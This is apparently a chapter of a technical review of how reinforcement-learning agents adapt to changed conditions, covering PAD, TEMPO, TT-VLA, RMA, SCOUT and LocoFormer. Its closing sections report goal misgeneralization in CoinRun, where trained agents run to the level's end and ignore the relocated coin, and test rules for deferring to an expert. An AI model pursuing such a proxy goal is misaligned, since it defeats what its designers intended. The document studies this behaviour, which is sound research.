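PAD recovered about 11% of the lost score for backgrounds, 7% for colors and 1% for camera position. Yoneda and colleagues conclude that PAD struggles to adapt. However, PAD gained 41 points for colors, almost the same as its average gain of 43 points in the original study. It recovered a smaller share of the loss here because the stronger distractions had lowered the policy's score far more.

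They also tested how much the prediction tasks contribute to ILA, this time starting from a different policy. With a changed background, this policy scored 228 without adaptation and 602 with ILA. Removing forward and inverse dynamics from ILA gave 615. Using only forward and inverse dynamics gave 176, worse than no adaptation, and was also worse than no adaptation with changed colors and camera positions.

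Their explanation is that the networks that predict dynamics also receive unfamiliar features, so these networks can push the encoder in the wrong direction. They trained the networks after the policy instead of alongside it, so this isn't a direct test of PAD. But it suggests that a prediction task needs a reasonably good encoder to start with.

ILA used random actions to collect data in the new environment, which a walking robot could not safely do on ice. It also relies on the agent encountering similar situations in both environments. If our robot now carries a heavy load and leans forward much of the time, matching its features to those from training could remove the lean from the policy's input. On a physical arm that had to reach a marked target, ILA raised the success rate from 15% to about 90% over 20 attempts.

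### Information that inverse dynamics can leave out

Inverse dynamics also has a weakness that better training wouldn't remove. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) ask whether features ideal for such a task necessarily contain what the agent needs. They call a representation *sufficient* if any two states with the same features have the same optimal Q-value for every action, so that an agent can learn the best policy from the features alone.

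They prove by counterexample that inverse dynamics does not guarantee this. It can fail with *exogenous* features, which change independently of the agent's actions. In one of their examples, a car at a traffic light either stays put or accelerates. The action can be inferred from the car's speed before and after, whether the light is red or green. An encoder that discards the light's color therefore makes no errors on the inverse dynamics task, but a policy that uses its features lacks the information needed to choose when to go.

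Requiring the features to also predict the current reward doesn't solve the problem, because a waiting car may earn the same reward at a red light as at a green one. The rewards differ only after the car drives off.

Rakelly and colleagues ran an experiment in which the agent moved a paddle to catch falling fruit. They trained an encoder on 50,000 transitions collected with random actions, froze it, and then trained a policy on its features. The paddle's movement reveals the action, but the fruit falls regardless of what the agent does. With inverse dynamics features, the policy learned more slowly and reached a lower return. A separate network also made large errors in predicting the fruit's position from these features. The problem became worse when the background contained random colored circles.

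An alternative is to choose features that, together with the action, contain as much information as possible about the next features. With Z_t for the features and A_t for the action, the objective is:

H(Z_{t+1}) − H(Z_{t+1} | Z_t, A_t)

The entropy H measures uncertainty. The first term rewards features that vary, so giving every image the same features no longer achieves the best score. The second term rewards features that are easy to predict. Rakelly and colleagues prove that features that maximize this objective are sufficient for any reward function. In the catching game, these features worked at least as well as features learned from rewards alone. However, they must include everything predictable in the scene, even irrelevant things such as a ticking clock on the wall.

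PAD is better protected than the encoder in this experiment because it also trains on rewards. If the traffic light matters for reward, this trains the encoder to represent it. During use, PAD updates the encoder only on the inverse dynamics error, which may not penalize an update that weakens the feature for the light. If the policy still brakes at red, that offers some protection, because the color helps to predict the action when the speeds alone don't determine it. Hansen and colleagues found no general decline over long episodes, but tasks like walking or balancing a pole are a poor test of this risk because most of what matters in them responds to the agent's actions.

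Objects unrelated to the agent's actions don't help to predict those actions, so training on inverse dynamics does less to make the encoder represent them. "Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment" presents this as an advantage. In a ball-in-cup task with colored shapes added to the scene, an ordinary policy scored 177, the network with inverse dynamics 482 and PAD 545. Ignoring the shapes was correct in this task, but inverse dynamics can't distinguish them from objects that matter even though the agent doesn't control them, such as traffic lights.

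### A frozen critic instead of rewards

A proxy closer to the task is the critic, which predicts future reward. Developers often discard it after training. Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, instead keep it on the robot and adjust the policy to raise its estimates. Their simplest method, QMAX, freezes the critic Q and reduces the following loss over B recent observations:

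loss = −(1/B) Σ Q(o_i, π(o_i))

In simulation, QMAX stores the last 16,000 observations. Every 128 steps, it draws 2,000 of them at random and makes one small update to the policy. The stored observations take up only about 3 megabytes.

One of the two components TEMPO adds changes which observations the robot keeps in memory. Each observation gets the score 1/(Q + ε), where Q is the critic's estimate of the return and ε is a small constant. The memory keeps the observations with the highest scores, which are those with the lowest estimated returns. Updates also use the highest-scoring observations most often. A Q of 20 gives a score of about 0.05, and a Q of 100 gives about 0.01. This works only if the estimates are positive, since a Q of −5 would give a score of about −0.2 and rank the worst situation last.

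The other component is an entropy bonus. TEMPO's critic predicts a probability for each of several possible returns, and Q is the probability-weighted average of these returns. TEMPO maximizes Q + 0.5H, where H is the entropy of the prediction. For example, suppose the critic gives one action a 100% chance of earning 50, and another a 25% chance of earning 0, a 50% chance of earning 50 and a 25% chance of earning 100. Both have a Q of 50, but the second has an entropy of 1.04 and the first has 0, so TEMPO scores the second 0.52 higher.

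Zhang's power-grid controller hands over control when the critic's estimates disagree, whereas TEMPO favors actions with uncertain returns. Alfarra and colleagues argue that this preference keeps the policy from settling on actions for which the critic is overconfident. In one severe test, QMAX lowered the entropy from 1.15 to 1.05, while TEMPO raised it to 1.41 and earned more reward. But the memory of hard cases contributed more than the entropy bonus in nearly every comparison.

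### How large the gains are

The main tests used a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Its policy had trained only on flat ground, without domain randomization. In the hardest tests, the robot carried an extra weight on a slippery or rocky surface. On flat ground without the weight, it scored 25.6.

| Condition | No adaptation | QMAX | TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg on calf, friction 0.10 | 9.2 | 9.7 | 10.4 |
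| 2 kg on calf, 6 cm rocks | 14.5 | 15.9 | 17.5 |
| 5 kg on torso, friction 0.10 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| 5 kg on torso, 6 cm rocks | 7.8 | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| Average of all eight combinations | 11.2 | 12.3 | 14.1 |

The paper's abstract gives the improvement as up to 80% and its introduction as up to 50%, without explaining either figure. The best result in these combined tests is 87%, for the heavy torso on 6 cm rocks, and the four combinations with a heavy torso average 49.8%. Over all eight combinations, TEMPO's average improvement is 26%. These percentages are large partly because the unadapted scores are low, and even the 87% gain recovers only 38% of the reward the robot had lost.

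A policy trained only on flat ground also leaves much room for improvement, so a designer should expect less improvement than the main results show if the policy has already trained on varied terrain. TEMPO still helped on rocky ground when the policy had trained with domain randomization. It also helped when the robot used Rapid Motor Adaptation, which infers hidden conditions from recent movements.

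On a physical Go2 with weights attached to two legs, the policy adapted for four minutes using the robot's own processors. The team then tested it on five movement commands, with five three-second trials each. The average score rose about 10%, from 89.8 to 98.7, and scores improved for every command.

The score adds up exp(−‖v_command − v‖²) over 150 steps, where v is the robot's horizontal velocity, so perfect tracking would earn 150. As published, this formula would give a robot that stood still about 102 points on average, more than either policy earned. The formula may omit a scaling constant that would lower the motionless robot's score. Until that is clear, it is hard to interpret the 10% improvement as better walking. The physical test also didn't include QMAX, so we can't tell what TEMPO's additions contributed there.

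### When the critic is confidently wrong

A critic learns the returns that actions earn under the training dynamics. For example, long strides might earn 90 on dry ground and short strides 80, while on ice long strides earn 20 and short strides 60. If the observations look the same on both surfaces, the critic's estimates will be higher for long strides on ice too. QMAX will then lengthen the robot's stride, and its loss will improve while the robot falls more often. An entropy bonus won't correct this if the critic's uncertainty is the same for both strides.

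The critic can still be useful when a shift moves the robot into unusual postures in which the same corrections work as before. For example, a heavy load may tilt the body further than usual. The policy has had little training in that posture, but the critic may correctly estimate that moving a leg outwards is better than continuing to walk. This would also explain why a memory of situations with low estimates helps. In the eight combined tests, TEMPO gained an average of 4.1 points on rocks but only 1.7 on slippery floors. This difference fits the explanation, although the rocky and slippery tests may also have differed in difficulty.

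Adaptation did not damage normal walking in these experiments. When the simulated robot returned to flat ground after a series of increasingly severe shifts, it immediately performed as well as the original policy. A likely reason is that training had already tuned the policy to the critic in familiar situations, so QMAX and TEMPO had little to change. Alfarra and colleagues also tried penalizing departures from the original policy, but this only reduced the gains. They acknowledge that adaptation may fail if the critic is badly wrong under the new conditions.

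In *FAR*, Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026) warn that ordinary critics tend to overestimate returns in unfamiliar states that follow a failure. For its robot arms, FAR therefore uses a more conservative critic, which learns mainly from actions in the recorded demonstrations. After a failed attempt, FAR finds the actions after which the critic's estimate fell most, trains the policy to prefer alternatives, and tries again without resetting the scene.

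FAR needs to know whether each attempt succeeded, so it is not fully reward-free. This feedback can stop the robot from repeating a failed attempt just because the critic rates it highly. On six simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 47.0% with one policy and no retries to 63.4% with FAR, which allows up to five attempts. But a baseline that appears only to retry reached 59.1%, so most of the improvement came from more attempts.

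### Estimated progress as a reward

Bhardwaj and colleagues used an estimate of task progress to detect faults in vision-language-action models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, turn such an estimate into a reward:

r_t = p_t − p_{t−1}

Here p_t is the estimated progress after step t, between 0 and 1. If it rises from 0.40 to 0.45, the reward is 0.05, and if it then falls to 0.42, the next reward is −0.03. VLAC, a pretrained model, estimates progress from the images and the instruction.

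Their method, TT-VLA, updates the policy every eight steps within a single episode. It uses a version of PPO without a critic, because an episode contains too little data to train one. A critic could also cancel out the reward. Suppose the critic correctly predicts the remaining progress and future rewards aren't discounted. When progress rises from 0.40 to 0.45, the robot receives a reward of 0.05, but the predicted remaining reward falls from 0.60 to 0.55. The action's advantage is then zero, which gives PPO no learning signal.

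TT-VLA therefore treats the immediate change in progress as the entire value of an action. PPO makes actions with positive rewards more probable and those with negative rewards less probable, but limits how strongly each update responds to large changes in probability. Using only immediate progress gives quick feedback but penalizes useful detours. If the robot has to put down a cup to get a better grip, estimated progress may fall, and TT-VLA will then discourage the action even if it is necessary.

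Liu and colleagues tested four models on 15 simulated pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects, instructions, images or starting positions. TT-VLA improved 56 of the 60 results and left the other four unchanged. The average gain for each model and type of change was small, between 0.8 and 3.8 percentage points. Gains on individual tasks varied more. OpenVLA's success rate rose from 36.3% to 42.9% when the object moved mid-episode, but only from 41.3% to 42.1% when the robot started in an unfamiliar pose.

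Each result comes from 240 trials, so a difference of 2 points on one task could easily be due to chance. The consistent direction of the differences is better evidence. But the learning rate and one other setting were chosen from short lists of options, and if the choice was based on test results, it would have favored the adapted policy. The team also tested OpenVLA on a physical arm, with ten trials on each of nine tasks, and reports improvements.

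Liu and colleagues show that the choice of reward matters by comparing TT-VLA with two proxies from language models, on three tasks and two models. The first proxy trains the model to assign a higher probability to the input it receives. The second, majority voting, samples several actions and rewards those that match the most common one. Compared with no adaptation, the first proxy lowered the success rate in four of the six cases and majority voting lowered it in five, although some of the differences were tiny. Voting can reinforce an error because if seven of ten sampled actions reach for the wrong object, those seven get the reward.

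Estimated progress is more closely related to the task, but the estimator can also fail in unfamiliar conditions. Bhardwaj and colleagues' probe, for example, made little use of the instruction. An estimator with that flaw would reward a robot for steadily bringing the wrong fruit, and each update would make the mistake more likely.

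## Experiments on inferring hidden conditions from recent experience

PAD and TEMPO adapt a policy by changing its weights during use. An agent can also keep its weights fixed, estimate a condition it can't observe, and act on the estimate. For example, our walking robot can learn during training to estimate friction from its commanded torques and the resulting movements, and to walk on each kind of ground.

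### What a slip reveals

In a simple case, Bayes' rule gives the best possible estimate:

odds of ice after a step = odds before × P(result | ice) / P(result | dry ground)

Suppose the robot's feet slip on 80% of steps on ice and 10% of steps on dry ground, and it initially assigns each surface a probability of 0.5. One slip multiplies the odds of ice by 8, which raises the probability of ice to 0.89. A second slip raises it to 0.98. If the robot had not slipped on the first step, the probability would have fallen to 0.18. If its feet slipped equally often on both surfaces, the probability would stay at 0.5 no matter how many steps it took, as with worlds A and B.

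The starting probability also matters. If the robot expects ice on only 1% of its walks, one slip raises the probability of ice to 7%, two to 39% and three to 84%. If the starting probability is zero, no number of slips will raise it.

The robot can therefore infer a hidden condition only if the condition has a detectable effect on its experience. Its training must also have covered that kind of variation, so that it could learn what effect to expect.

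### Hidden-parameter decision processes

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, define a family of environments that differ only in a few hidden numbers, such as the weight and length of a bat. A *hidden-parameter MDP* is an MDP whose transition function P(s′ | s, a, θ) also depends on these numbers, written θ. At the start of each task, θ is drawn from a fixed distribution, and it stays constant until the task ends. The agent doesn't observe θ, but it knows when a new task begins.

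This problem is easier than a general partially observable MDP because an agent that knew θ would face an ordinary MDP, and θ doesn't change while the agent is estimating it. The assumption that θ stays fixed fails when a robot walks from dry pavement onto ice. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) lets the parameter change during an episode and affect the reward as well as the transitions.

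Doshi-Velez and Konidaris tested their method on two tasks. In Cartpole, they varied the mass and length of the pole, but the best policy was always to push the cart towards the side the pole was falling on. Estimating θ helped the agent predict the pole's motion, but the agent didn't need to act differently. The missing information was therefore ignorable in Bleile's sense.

In Acrobot, a policy learned for one pair of masses generally does badly with another. The agent estimated the hidden parameters during each episode and recalculated its policy afterwards. It came close to the best achievable performance after 5 episodes, while an agent that started from one average model of all the training data took 15. The test masses lay within the range of the training data.

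### Rapid Motor Adaptation

A robot that may fall within a second can't wait five episodes. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, therefore trained a single policy that takes an estimate of the hidden conditions as an input. RMA stands for Rapid Motor Adaptation. Training takes place entirely in simulation and has two phases:

1. **Learn to walk with full information.** The simulator supplies 17 numbers that a real robot couldn't measure directly, including friction, the weight and position of the load, and the strength of each motor. An encoder μ compresses these numbers, e, into a vector of eight, z = μ(e). The policy receives z together with the robot's state and previous action. RL trains the encoder and the policy together, so z comes to contain what the policy needs to know about the conditions.
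2. **Learn to estimate z from experience.** A second network, φ, receives the states and actions of the last 50 steps, or half a second. The simulator still knows the true z, so φ can learn by supervised learning to minimize ‖φ(history) − z‖².

In the second phase, the robot walks using φ's estimates, which are poor at first. If it had used the true z, φ would have trained only on smooth walking and might have failed after the first stumble. DAgger solves the same problem for imitation learning. On the real robot, φ updates its estimate ten times a second, while the policy acts a hundred times a second.

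Kumar and colleagues tested RMA in a simulation where conditions changed about once a second on average. They averaged the success rates over three trained policies, running each for 1,000 episodes.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Policy that receives the true z | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Policy trained on varied conditions, without an estimate | 62.4% |
| Policy that receives estimates of the 17 physical quantities | 56.5% |
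| RMA's policy without φ | 52.1% |

The 11-point gain over the policy trained on varied conditions is the fairest measure of how much estimation helps. Comparing RMA with and without φ is less fair, because without φ the policy lacks an input it learned to depend on. Estimating the physical quantities directly worked much less well. Different combinations of these quantities can have the same effect on the robot's movements, and φ doesn't need to distinguish combinations that call for the same action.

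A physical robot with plastic-covered feet crossed an oily patch in 90% of attempts. In one recorded run, two components of the estimated z changed when the robot began to slip and kept their new values while it was on the oil. The robot could adapt only after it had slipped. Kumar and colleagues report that sudden drops on stairs sometimes made the robot fall, and they recommend adding a camera. The robot's past movements give no information about a step it hasn't yet taken, but a camera could show the step before the robot's foot reached it.

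### When it pays to test the ground

RMA's policy learns to act on the true z, so it never learns what to do when z is uncertain. A network that minimizes squared error predicts an average when the evidence is ambiguous. If z were 1 on ice and 0 on dry ground, and both were equally likely, φ would minimize its error by outputting 0.5 before the first step. The policy might treat this as a moderately slippery surface and choose a gait that suits neither ice nor dry ground.

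The robot may do better by testing the ground first. Suppose ice and dry ground are equally likely. A fast gait earns 10 points on dry ground and −10 on ice, and a slow gait earns 2 on either. Without more information, the slow gait is best. A careful test step loses 1 point and slips at the rates given above. If it slips, the robot should walk slowly. If it doesn't, the probability of ice falls to 0.18, and the fast gait earns 6.4 on average. Testing first therefore earns 0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 6.4 − 1 = 3.4 on average, compared with 2 without the test. A robot that already knew the surface would never take the test step, so training a policy with the true z does not encourage it.

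*Meta-reinforcement learning* can teach an agent to run such tests. It trains the agent on many environments so that it learns to adapt to new ones. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) uses a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next. At each step, the network receives the observation, its last action, the last reward and a signal for whether the episode has ended. Its memory lasts for several episodes in the same environment and resets when the environment changes.

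Training slowly adjusts the agent's weights to maximize total reward over all the episodes in an environment. After training, the weights can stay fixed, because the agent stores what it learns about a new environment in its memory. According to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximizing total reward over all the episodes also makes the agent explore quickly, since early discoveries can earn rewards in later episodes.

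Duan and colleagues tested RL² on slot machines that each paid 1 point with an unknown probability. With 5 machines and 10 pulls, it earned 6.7 points on average, compared with 5.0 for random choices and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a method that is optimal for a closely related problem. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it earned 439 points and the Gittins index earned 464. The same network matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate it, so the network could represent a better strategy than RL had found. These agents received rewards during the test, which our robot usually wouldn't.

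An agent can also represent its uncertainty explicitly. A *Bayes-adaptive* agent treats its current belief about the environment as part of the state, so it can weigh an action's immediate reward against the value of the information the action would reveal. Exact calculations are feasible only for very small problems. VariBAD (Zintgraf et al., 2020) approximates them with a learned encoder that turns the agent's history into a belief about a hidden task variable.

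### Poor generalization as a hidden condition

A similar uncertainty arises even when the agent observes the whole state, because training may not have taught it to interpret what it observes reliably. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time, or read a map that always shows the right place. The robot can learn to read every map from the training zoos perfectly, so it comes to rely on maps. But if it then reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would be better.

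Ghosh and colleagues formalize this as an *epistemic POMDP*. The training data D is compatible with many possible environments M, and the agent doesn't know which of them it will face. If its prior beliefs are correct, the expected return of a policy π in the test is:

J(π) = Σ P(M | D) · J_M(π)

Here J_M(π) is the return of policy π in environment M. The best policy under this objective generally needs memory, because what happens during an episode provides evidence about M.

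In one experiment, an agent had to guess the category of a clothing image and could keep guessing until it was right. In training, the best policy was to give the correct answer at once. An agent trained with standard Q-learning therefore always gave the same answer for the same image, so if its first guess on a new image was wrong, it repeated that guess until the episode ended. An agent that eliminated its wrong guesses did equally well in training but better on new images.

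For example, suppose the agent gives one category a probability of 64% and another 36%. Elimination leads to 0.36 wrong guesses on average. An agent without a memory does best by choosing at random, in proportion to the square roots of these probabilities, and makes 0.96 wrong guesses on average. Always guessing the likelier category succeeds on the first guess in 64% of cases and never succeeds in the rest.

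Their practical method, LEEP, trains four policies on different samples of the training levels and penalizes each for departing from a combined policy. After training on 200 levels per game, it did better than PPO on new levels of three video games and about as well on a fourth. The result supports the idea that an agent should hedge when it is uncertain. LEEP's policies have no memory, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent can infer its situation from experience.

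### A longer memory for walking

RMA's half second of history is enough to detect a slippery floor, but other changes may take longer to detect. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained a single policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The policy's input doesn't specify which body it controls. The policy is a transformer that can use information from several hundred past steps, or about 18 seconds in the paper's example configuration. Its memory continues after a fall, so a failed attempt can inform the next one. Like RMA and unlike RL², the policy uses only past states and actions, not rewards.

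The simulated tests used ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set. A score of 1 means the robot got all the way to its goal.

| Method | Average over ten robots | TRON1 (two legs, no ankles) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the test robot itself | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LocoFormer after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer without practice | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Given the robot's dimensions, with a short memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
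| Recurrent network with the same training | 0.37 | 0.03 |

The policy with a short memory did badly on TRON1 even though it received a description of the robot's body, which suggests that a few seconds of experience can be more useful than such a description. But the recurrent network, of the type used in RL², did far worse than LocoFormer with the same training, so a network can receive the relevant history and still fail to learn how to use it.

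LocoFormer also controlled physical robots with damage that its training had not included. When the team locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, then learned within 2 to 3 seconds to walk on the other three legs. After they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place for 7 to 8 seconds before it began moving forward with large swings of its thighs. A robot walking on two legs without ankle motors fell on its first attempt but walked steadily on its third. Liu and colleagues present these as demonstrations and give no success rates, so we don't know how often such recoveries fail.

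### Correcting a belief after a failed attempt

A network that infers the hidden condition from a history in a single pass may do so incorrectly, and its estimate is not then checked against what happened. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) introduced SCOUT, which adds this check for robot arms. SCOUT stores its estimate of the hidden condition in a vector q. One network uses q to choose an action, and another uses it to predict the action's outcome. After each attempt, SCOUT adjusts q by gradient descent to reduce the prediction error across all attempts so far, while keeping all network weights fixed.

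Suppose a robot has to lift an uneven bar that tilts 5 degrees for every centimeter between the grip and the center of mass. The robot grips the middle and expects no tilt, but the bar tilts 15 degrees to the left. The robot would have predicted this tilt if it had believed the center of mass was 3 cm to the left, so the update moves q towards that belief and the robot grips further left next time. A reward for success or failure would have shown only that the middle was wrong.

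A better prediction doesn't automatically lead to a better action. SCOUT's training therefore simulates a few failed attempts, updates q, and then adjusts all the networks so that the updated q leads to the correct next action. The simulator supplies this action, so SCOUT learns by imitation rather than from rewards.

Li and colleagues measured how many attempts were needed to succeed, averaged over 400 runs per task. They compared SCOUT with the same kind of policy without adaptation, and with a version that receives an encoding of all previous attempts but makes no gradient updates.

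| Task (hidden condition) | No adaptation | History encoder | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a brick (friction) | 6.39 | 3.92 | 3.37 |
| Push a bar (center of mass) | 7.95 | 4.65 | 4.14 |
| Pick up a bar (center of mass) | 4.96 | 3.36 | 2.83 |
| Open a box (one of two ways) | 2.41 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| Turn a faucet (one of two ways) | 2.22 | 1.61 | 1.54 |

In every task, at least three quarters of the improvement came from using the history at all. The further gain from updating q was statistically significant in every task except the faucet, where little room for improvement remained. If both directions are equally likely, trying one and then the other takes 1.5 attempts on average.

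The updates helped more with doors that looked alike but opened in different ways. SCOUT fully opened 97% of them within 20 steps, compared with 68% for the history encoder and 61% without adaptation. On a physical arm, SCOUT needed an average of 2.2 attempts to pick up an uneven bar, compared with 3.3 without adaptation, and 2.9 attempts to push it, compared with 5.6. The physical test didn't include the history encoder.

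SCOUT's beliefs also transferred between objects. After failed attempts on one door, the team used the resulting q to choose an action for a different door that opened the same way. The policy's preferred actions were in the right direction 91% of the time, compared with 26% without adaptation, so q contained information about how both doors opened, not only about the first door.

SCOUT predicts a compressed encoding of each outcome, and in the door tests it needed an extra training objective to keep the encodings informative. Without that objective, the network gave nearly every outcome the same encoding, so the prediction errors contained almost no information for correcting q, and the success rate fell from 97% to 73%.

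### Conditions that training did not cover

Kumar and colleagues argue that training should cover the situations the robot will encounter. Their simulated tests went only slightly beyond the training range, with loads of up to 7 kg instead of 6 kg, for example. The physical robot carried up to 12 kg with a high success rate, although they ran only about five trials per condition. The effects of a heavier load are similar to those in training but stronger, so the robot's estimate may still change in the right direction.

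Li and colleagues tested this more directly by dividing the range of each hidden condition into five segments. They trained SCOUT on the first, third and fifth segments, then tested it on all five.

| Task | Segments used in training | Held-out segments | No adaptation, trained on the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a brick | 3.14 | 3.36 | 6.39 |
| Push a bar | 4.48 | 6.34 | 7.95 |
| Pick up a bar | 2.25 | 4.56 | 4.96 |

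SCOUT needed about twice as many attempts to pick up bars from the held-out segments, which left it only slightly ahead of the policy without adaptation. Both held-out segments lie between segments that SCOUT trained on, so the test does not measure how it handles values beyond that range or a new kind of hidden condition. Alfarra and colleagues, who developed TEMPO, note that learned estimators often need retraining once conditions drift beyond those in training.

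LocoFormer's recoveries from unfamiliar damage are an apparent exception to this. Its training varied the robots' bodies so widely that it may have learned general ways of finding a workable gait. Liu and colleagues designed that variety by hand and acknowledge that this might be hard for other tasks.

An agent can also become confident in a wrong explanation. Suppose our robot's model includes only ice and dry ground, and the robot walks onto wet leaves, where its feet slip on half of all steps. If it slips on 10 of 20 steps, Bayes' rule gives ice a probability of 99.7%, because so many slips are even less likely on dry ground than on ice. If leaves require a different gait from ice, the robot will choose the wrong one. But ice would produce 10 or fewer slips in 20 steps only about 0.3% of the time, so a detector that checked how well the best explanation fits could still raise an alarm.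 SCOUT already calculates a prediction error that might work for this check, but Li and colleagues use it only to update the belief.

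## Experiments in which the agent's features omit what matters

Wet leaves change how often the robot's feet slip, so its experience contains evidence that its explanation is wrong. An agent has less evidence of this kind if its features omit what changed, or if its sensors never captured it. Much of the evidence on omitted features comes from one simple video game.

### The coin that moved

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. The level ends when the character gets the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps.

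In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 such levels with PPO and then put the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal.

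In training, running to the end and getting the coin always earned the same reward, so the reward didn't teach the agent to distinguish between them. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents missed the coin far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents learned to collect coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level.

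The policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, and in a test on 950 images, whether a coin was present made no discernible difference to its estimates. The policy had learned to move right. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic valued the spot in front of the wall most. If we adapted this policy to raise the critic's estimates, as QMAX does, the agent would probably learn to stop at the wall and still ignore the coin.

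Which substitute an agent learns depends partly on which features its network learns most easily. In one maze, the goal during training was always a yellow line. When the trained agent had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that some features influence agents' choices more than others. A feature of an agent's first training goal can still influence the agent after a second stage of training on a goal that lacks it.

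### Asking for help in CoinRun

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent could avoid this mistake by asking for help. The *weak agent* had trained with the coin always at the far right, and the *expert* with the coin in random places. The weak agent played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and at every step a rule determined whether the expert's action replaced its own.

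Five of the rules used the weak agent's uncertainty about its next action. It asked for help in the following cases:

- Its most likely action had a low probability.
- The action it had drawn at random from its probabilities had a low probability.
- Its most likely action had a low logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability.
- The action it had drawn had a low logit.
- The entropy of its action probabilities was high.

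Suppose the agent gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and draws the third. With a threshold of 0.4, the agent would ask for help under the second rule but not under the first.

Two more rules used Deep SVDD, the anomaly detector that also appears in YRC-Bench. Deep SVDD trains a network to map normal inputs into the smallest possible sphere, then scores new inputs by their distance from the center. One rule applied it to the raw image, and the other applied it to the features from the weak agent's penultimate layer.

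Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds at percentiles of the scores in the training levels. With the threshold for the most likely action at the 20th percentile, for example, the agent would have asked for help in 20% of training steps. In the test levels, the share of steps in which the agent asked for help also matched these percentiles very closely. The agent was therefore about as uncertain overall as in training, even though the coin had moved. A detector that used this uncertainty to distinguish test steps from training steps would have an AUROC close to 0.5.

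All seven rules led to more coins than the weak agent collected alone. The five action-based rules performed about equally well, Deep SVDD on raw images did slightly better, and Deep SVDD on the agent's features did clearly better. But asking at random, with the same probability at every step, beat all five action-based rules and roughly matched both versions of Deep SVDD.

The action-based rules mostly asked for help at the far right wall, after the agent had passed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realize at the wall that there is no coin and that the level isn't ending as expected. A simpler possible explanation is that the agent had little or no practice at standing by the wall while the level continued, because in training the coin stood next to the wall and ended the level. The agent could then be uncertain there without representing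 the coin at all.

A rule that makes all its requests at the wall gets no expert actions in the 20 steps around the coin. Random requests do better because some come early enough. If the agent asks in a random 10% of steps, it gets an average of two expert actions in those 20 steps and has an 88% chance of getting at least one.

### Two reference policies

To find out how much better a rule could do, Trinh and colleagues used PPO to train two reference policies directly on the test levels, much like the oracle in YRC-Bench. Each chose at every step between the weak agent's action and the expert's. One received the raw image and the other the weak agent's features. Both reference policies did far better than the seven rules and random asking, and even better than the expert playing alone. They asked for help in the following shares of steps:

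| Input | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Weak agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy given the raw image deferred to the expert only when a coin was present. The policy given the weak agent's features tended to defer near ledges, where the expert could choose the right jump. Many coins in the test levels lay on ledges, so this worked well without any information about the coin.

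The feature-based policy may ask for help more often, however. If the coin were present in a fifth of all steps, the image-based policy would ask in about 2% of all steps and the feature-based policy in about 12%. The strategy would also fail if coins no longer tended to lie on ledges.

Trinh and colleagues infer that the weak agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. They suggest that PPO fails to capture parts of the world that aren't immediately relevant to reward, and that any help-seeking rule based on such an agent's internal state will be fundamentally limited.

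### Did the agent really not represent the coin?

The request rates are indirect evidence for this, because a policy can ignore information in its inputs, especially if it has found another strategy that works. A more direct test would train a classifier to tell from the weak agent's features whether a coin is visible. Li and colleagues did something similar for novel images, but Trinh and colleagues report no such test.

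The explanation based on ledges also doesn't quite fit the figures. If coins often lie on ledges and the policy makes requests near ledges, we would expect more requests when a coin is present, but there were fewer than half as many. Perhaps the policy encountered many ledges without coins, or the features did carry some information about the coin. Comparing similar ledges with and without a coin would help decide between these explanations.

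Langosco and colleagues trained their agent in much the same way, but it did show slight signs of responding to the coin. They calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it less often. They also measured which pixels most affected the critic's estimate. The end wall had the largest effect, but the coin sometimes had an effect too, and they concluded that it might be somewhat important.

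An agent can also represent an object and still go somewhere else. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in a 5 by 5 region in the top right corner. They tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them and otherwise usually headed for the corner.

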